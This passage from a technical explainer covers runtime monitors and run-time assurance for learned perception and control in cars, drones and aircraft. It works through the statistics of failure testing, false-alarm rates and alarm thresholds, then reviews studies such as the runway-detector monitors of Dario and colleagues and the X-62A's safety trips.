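Engineers could avoid most of this theory by running the finished system, monitor included, and counting failures. The difficulty is the number of trials. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

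$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

Testing the model and its monitor separately takes nearly as many trials as testing them together. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 trials and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, so that one trial in a million ends in an undetected failure. Engineers can show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1% if the monitor catches 299 failures in a row, but the model takes about three million trials to produce that many. They can get failures sooner by testing in bad weather or in simulation, but the 1% then applies only to failures under those conditions.

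The trials also have to be independent and representative of actual use. A thousand video frames from one foggy drive may provide little more evidence than a single trial, and three million trials in summer don't establish an upper bound on the failure rate in snow. If engineers retrain the model, they may have to repeat the trials.

Representative testing puts an upper limit on how much a condition missing from the tests can add to the overall failure rate. If none of 3,000 representative trips involved fresh snow, then snow probably affects at most 0.1% of trips, and a model that always failed in it would add at most 0.1 percentage points to that rate. Engineers can apply this limit only to a condition they named before looking at the data, because some combination of circumstances will always be absent from the data.

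Flight testing needs far fewer trials because each one also checks a physical formula. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so test pilots who measure it to within 1 knot in level flight also know it to within 1.4 knots in a 2 g turn. They can confirm this with a few turns instead of flying three million to show that stalls above that speed are rare.

Physics also rules out most of the awkward possibilities, such as an aircraft that is safe at 140 and 160 knots but stalls at 150. Engineers have no comparable reason to rule out such a gap in a neural network's performance, and adversarial examples show that a network can make errors on inputs very close to ones it handles correctly.

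Averages are an intermediate case. In the brightness experiment by Guérin and colleagues, accuracy fell gradually, so an engineer could reasonably estimate it at an untested brightness from the results at brightnesses on either side. But the gradual fall is a pattern from past experiments that no law guarantees, and a few hundred labelled images at the untested brightness would be better evidence.

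## When should an alarm take control away from the learned system?

Discarding a single output of a learned system often does little harm, because the camera takes another picture a fraction of a second later and the system produces a new output. Reversion, which means switching to a simpler controller or a human, is much more disruptive. A landing aircraft has to climb away and try again, and a car may stop in a traffic lane. A monitor that is good enough for rejecting single outputs can therefore be far too quick to take control away.

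### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a learned system fails on one input in 1,000. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and flags 5% of the good cases.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 100 | 90 |
| Good cases | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are right. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor would have to flag only 0.09% of good cases and still catch 90% of failures.

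These alarms are still informative, since the chance of failure is 1.8% when one sounds, up from 0.1%. Acting on them makes sense if a miss is more than about 55 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well be true if acting means skipping one picture, but probably not if it means an emergency stop on a motorway. Engineers can therefore use milder responses for weak alarms. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, and at night it could turn up its headlights.

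### Choosing a threshold without examples of failure

When engineers have few failures to work from, they often set the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of good cases. This limits false alarms but not the number of failures the monitor misses.

Dang and colleagues compared the 5% rule with a threshold that maximises

$$g = \sqrt{\text{share of errors caught} \times \text{share of correct answers accepted}}$$

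Engineers can calculate $g$ from ordinary test images, because the model gets some of those wrong too. Thresholds chosen this way balanced misses and false alarms better than the 5% rule did. Dang and colleagues first tried the F1 score, a popular alternative, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every test image.

However, $g$ does not depend on how rare failures are. The monitor in the example scores √(0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.92, although 98% of its alarms are false. For reversion, it makes more sense to start from the rate of false takeovers that people will tolerate. At ten images a second, a limit of one per 1,000 hours allows one false alarm in 36 million images. A few thousand test images are too few to set a threshold that meets this limit.

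Engineers who collect unfamiliar inputs to tune the threshold will usually want to train the model on them, and the inputs are then no longer unfamiliar. The National Academies call this drawback paradoxical.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A monitor can raise far fewer false alarms if it triggers reversion only after several flags in a row. The next table assumes the example monitor's errors are independent from one picture to the next.

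| Flags required in a row | Average time between false takeovers | Chance of catching a failure that lasts exactly that many pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 90% |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 73% |
| 6 | 1,900 hours | 53% |

In practice, errors in successive pictures are not independent. If water on the lens causes a false flag in one picture, it will probably cause one in the next, so waiting for six pictures does very little to prevent a false takeover. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers train a perception model on shuffled pictures from many trips, while a car on one trip will probably meet only one kind of weather. Engineers should therefore count false takeovers over whole trips rather than multiply error rates for single pictures.

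Waiting also uses up time. Reversion works only if

$$t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{fallback}} < t_{\text{warning}}$$

where $t_{\text{warning}}$ runs from the first flag to the moment when failure becomes unavoidable without the fallback's completed action. Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 75 metres to stop, and waiting for a third flag adds 6 metres. If its camera can pick out an obstacle at 150 metres, automatic braking works easily. A driver who needs eight seconds to take over would travel 240 metres before touching the brake. The same alarm is early enough for one fallback and much too late for the other.

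A monitor that catches fewer failures overall can be more useful if it catches them earlier. In the simulated robot tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs, SAFE-MLP caught 77% of failures by the end of the run but only 8% by halfway. SAFE-LSTM, a version that keeps a memory of earlier steps, caught 72% by the end and 37% by halfway. If recovery takes half the length of a run, SAFE-LSTM is the better trigger.

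Even an early alarm doesn't help if the fallback can't recover from the problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 simulated drives that failed despite having a monitor. In all 30, the fallback activated but was too weak to recover, particularly in dense traffic or where the route's checkpoints left little room.

### Wrong outputs and lost tasks

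Many wrong outputs do no harm. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues imagine a delivery drone whose vision network misses an unfamiliar breed of bird far away, and then misses a nearby tree. Both misses count equally as errors in a test of the network, but only missing the tree is likely to cause a crash. They argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot, including how it uses the network's outputs over time.

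The faster a drone flies, the less time it has to detect an obstacle and stop. Suppose its camera can show a tree from 40 metres away and takes ten pictures a second, and the drone needs 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. It can fail to detect the tree for 2.5 seconds, or about 25 pictures, and still stop. At 15 metres per second, the stopping distance grows to about 34 metres, and the drone can fail to detect the tree in only four pictures.

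If the network missed trees at random in 5% of pictures, 25 misses in a row would practically never happen. But if it missed every tree after dark, the drone would hit the first one in its path. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues therefore want monitors that distinguish sporadic errors, which the drone may be able to tolerate, from persistent ones. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also works at the level of the whole system, and defines the safety requirement as a set of unsafe states the system must avoid.

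*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a monitor built on this principle for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 pictures from clear mornings estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In one test, rain began after 20 seconds, and all 20 runs without a monitor ended off the runway.

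The aircraft has to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and its controller can tolerate estimates that are wrong by up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. The monitor must therefore catch errors larger than that, whether or not the picture looks unfamiliar. Its score comes from an ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, which ranks a new case among past ones, using 100 runs in mixed weather. Each run with a fault contributes only the first moment when the error exceeded the tolerance, so that hundreds of similar pictures from one run aren't treated as independent evidence.

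In 900 further runs, the miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those the monitor stopped would otherwise have done so. These results depend on calibration runs in the same mix of weather as the test.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a harder problem, finding the runway in single pictures taken during a landing approach. They put three in series:

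1. An ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll angle within 10 degrees of level.
2. An OOD monitor measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its tones are) and amount of edges. It rejects the picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training pictures.
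3. A model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network has made an error. It is a version of Outside-the-Box, with boxes drawn only around the internal values of correct detections.

The pictures came from LARD, a public collection of landing images made with Google Earth Studio. After removing training pictures outside the ODD, the team trained a small YOLOv5 network on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and used 1,458 pictures of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 pictures of 79 new runways. A picture counts as a failure if the network misses the runway, marks something else as one, or draws a box that matches the true one too loosely. (The overlap of the two boxes must be at least 70% of their combined area.)

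The study reports three measures, each as a share of all pictures:

- **Safety gain** is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- **Residual hazard** is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- **Availability cost** is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's own failure rate, here 20.2%. The last column below follows from the others.

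| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failure rate among accepted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
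| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch nearly half of the failures, but they do so by rejecting 41% of all pictures, and about three quarters of the rejected pictures were fine. Among the pictures that get through, the failure rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting 41% of pictures at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the monitors' 0.097.

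Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence, since the gains of three monitors that rejected pictures at random would also roughly add up. On these ordinary pictures, adding the OOD monitor to the other two doesn't lower the failure rate among accepted pictures.

The second experiment used copies of the test pictures corrupted in five ways, at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor can't detect the corruption because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stay the same. The ODD excludes fog and rain, but the data contain no weather readings for a monitor to check. These are the results at medium severity, as safety gain / residual hazard / availability cost.

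| Corruption | Failure rate with no monitor | OOD monitor | Model-scope monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 45.1% | 0.446 / 0.005 / 0.537 | 0.128 / 0.323 / 0.090 |
| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.421 / 0.000 / 0.579 | 0.094 / 0.327 / 0.116 |
| Fog | 26.1% | 0.199 / 0.062 / 0.587 | 0.057 / 0.204 / 0.086 |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 0.600 / 0.000 / 0.400 | 0.037 / 0.563 / 0.146 |

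The OOD monitor mostly switches the network off for whole conditions. It rejects every picture with defocus blur or noise and nearly every over-bright one, including the many that the network handles correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. An assessor would also want this for fog, which the approved conditions exclude. But the monitor misses frosted blur. The network fails on only 31% of the frosted-blur pictures the monitor rejects, compared with 39% of all frosted-blur pictures, so random rejection would have done better.

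The model-scope monitor does worst where the network fails most often. Under the heaviest noise, the network fails on 82% of pictures, and the monitor rejects 6% of the failures but 46% of the correct detections. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the internal values behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

Dario and colleagues say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three categories, and better ones exist. They also scored each picture separately, while a real landing system could combine evidence from hundreds of pictures, so the results don't show how many approaches an aircraft would have to abandon.

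### A flight test of an ODD monitor

An ODD monitor did much better in flight tests at the German Aerospace Center. For *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. Its network had to spot mannequins representing people on the landing site. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgment.

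In October 2022 they made twelve flights, some deliberately outside the limits, and recorded 6,993 pictures. They labelled 587 of these by hand.

| | All labelled pictures | Pictures inside the ODD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision (share of detections that were real mannequins) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

So leaving the ODD was a good warning of poor performance here, and the drone could detect this with ordinary sensors. The flights outside the limits were often far outside, at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so the comparison was easier than one near the boundary and doesn't show that 50 metres is the right limit. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins.

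For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01. No picture from the flights inside the ODD scored below 0.1 on that measure, so any threshold between the two values would have separated the blurred pictures from those without error. The team could choose the right measure because they knew what they had done to the lens.

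The monitor was not connected to the autopilot. In the team's design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects a picture, and a counter shows the number of rejections in the last 30 seconds. The pilot then decides whether to abort. Torens and colleagues also suggest placing warning boundaries inside the ODD so that a person has time to react.

The height and speed checks use measured quantities. But as the National Academies note, checking for fog might require computer vision, which makes its own mistakes.

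Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the learned system. If they return it as soon as the alarm clears, control may switch back and forth several times a minute, which engineers call chattering. They can prevent this by requiring a lower alarm score for the return than for the takeover. A stricter rule forbids any return during the flight, but then a single false alarm ends the system's use for the rest of it. With one false takeover every 14 minutes on average, the system would keep control for the whole of a one-hour flight only about 1% of the time.

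### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also use run-time assurance, which doesn't require them to define when a learned controller is competent. The learned controller operates without restriction until the aircraft's physical state comes near a limit, and then a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers verify the backup and the switch by conventional methods. This is similar to envelope protection, except that it overrides software rather than a pilot.

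The switch has to happen before the limit, while the backup can still prevent a violation. Let $x$ be the aircraft's state, $u$ the command that the learned controller proposes, and $f(x,u)$ the predicted state one time step later. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within all its limits. Then the rule is

$$\text{apply } u \text{ if } f(x,u) \in \mathcal{R}; \text{ otherwise switch to the backup}$$

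with some margin for wind and measurement error.

Take a minimum height as the limit. If the aircraft is sinking at speed $v$, the backup needs a time $t_d$ to respond, and it can then slow the descent at a rate $a$, the aircraft loses a height of

$$v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it levels out. With a delay of half a second and $a$ at 20 metres per second squared, that is 87.5 metres for a sink rate of 50 metres per second and 300 metres for 100. The switch should therefore happen much higher up in a steep dive. This calculation does for the backup what the stall formula does for a pilot, and it stays the same however often engineers retrain the learned controller. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for this design, leaves the choice of switching thresholds to the designers, as Torens and colleagues point out.

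The US Air Force's X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 fighter, shows how much freedom this can give a learned controller. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. They stayed unchanged when the Air Force gave the aircraft new computers for machine learning in 2022. The learned agents later flew mock dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

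The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. That would be impossible if each new version needed its own competence envelope. The X-62A still carries people as a further backup. Test pilots were aboard to disengage the AI if necessary during tests of missile-evasion software reported in February 2026, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

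Run-time assurance doesn't make the learned controller good at its task. An agent could lose every dogfight without coming near a safety limit. This is acceptable in a test programme, because losing a mock fight harms nobody.

### Normal readings and a wrong picture of the world

The method fails when the danger doesn't appear in the measured state. Suppose a vision network mistakes a taxiway for the runway beside it. The learned controller flies a smooth approach towards the taxiway, with normal airspeed, bank angle and rate of descent. The height falls towards zero, as it does on every landing. None of these quantities comes near its limit, so the backup never takes over.

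A limit on the distance from the runway's centre line would catch the mistake, but only if the aircraft can measure that distance without the network. Torens and colleagues describe an automatic taxiing system whose monitor uses position and inertial sensors, alongside computer vision, to detect large departures from the centre line. The independent measurement can be much less accurate than the network's. A position accurate to 10 metres is too coarse for steering along a centre line, but it is good enough to detect that the aircraft is heading for a taxiway 100 metres away. There may be no independent way to detect a pedestrian or a fallen branch.

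A check and its fallback give much less protection when they rely on the same sensor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a single sensing fault can invalidate both the check that permits a command and the fallback meant to replace that command.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone note that existing safety filters assume either that the aircraft's state is known perfectly or that an estimate of known accuracy is always available. Their method drops this assumption by combining a perception monitor with a fallback that doesn't rely on perception. In one simulation, a drone has to cross a road, using its camera to find its position. If the camera fails, the drone still has accurate readings of its speed and tilt and can land, but it must not land on the road.

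At every step, the drone's controller plans one route to the destination and another to a safe landing place that the drone can reach without the camera. Both routes begin with the same command, so if the camera fails after that command, the drone can still follow the second route. The drone slowed down when it reached the road and crossed only when it had a plan for landing on the far side. A version that looked for a landing place only after the camera failed came down on the road.

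The drone in these simulations had a perfect monitor that reported every camera failure immediately. The taxiing tests used a real monitor, and their guarantee allowed for some missed failures and required calibration runs that included the kind of failure the monitor was meant to catch.
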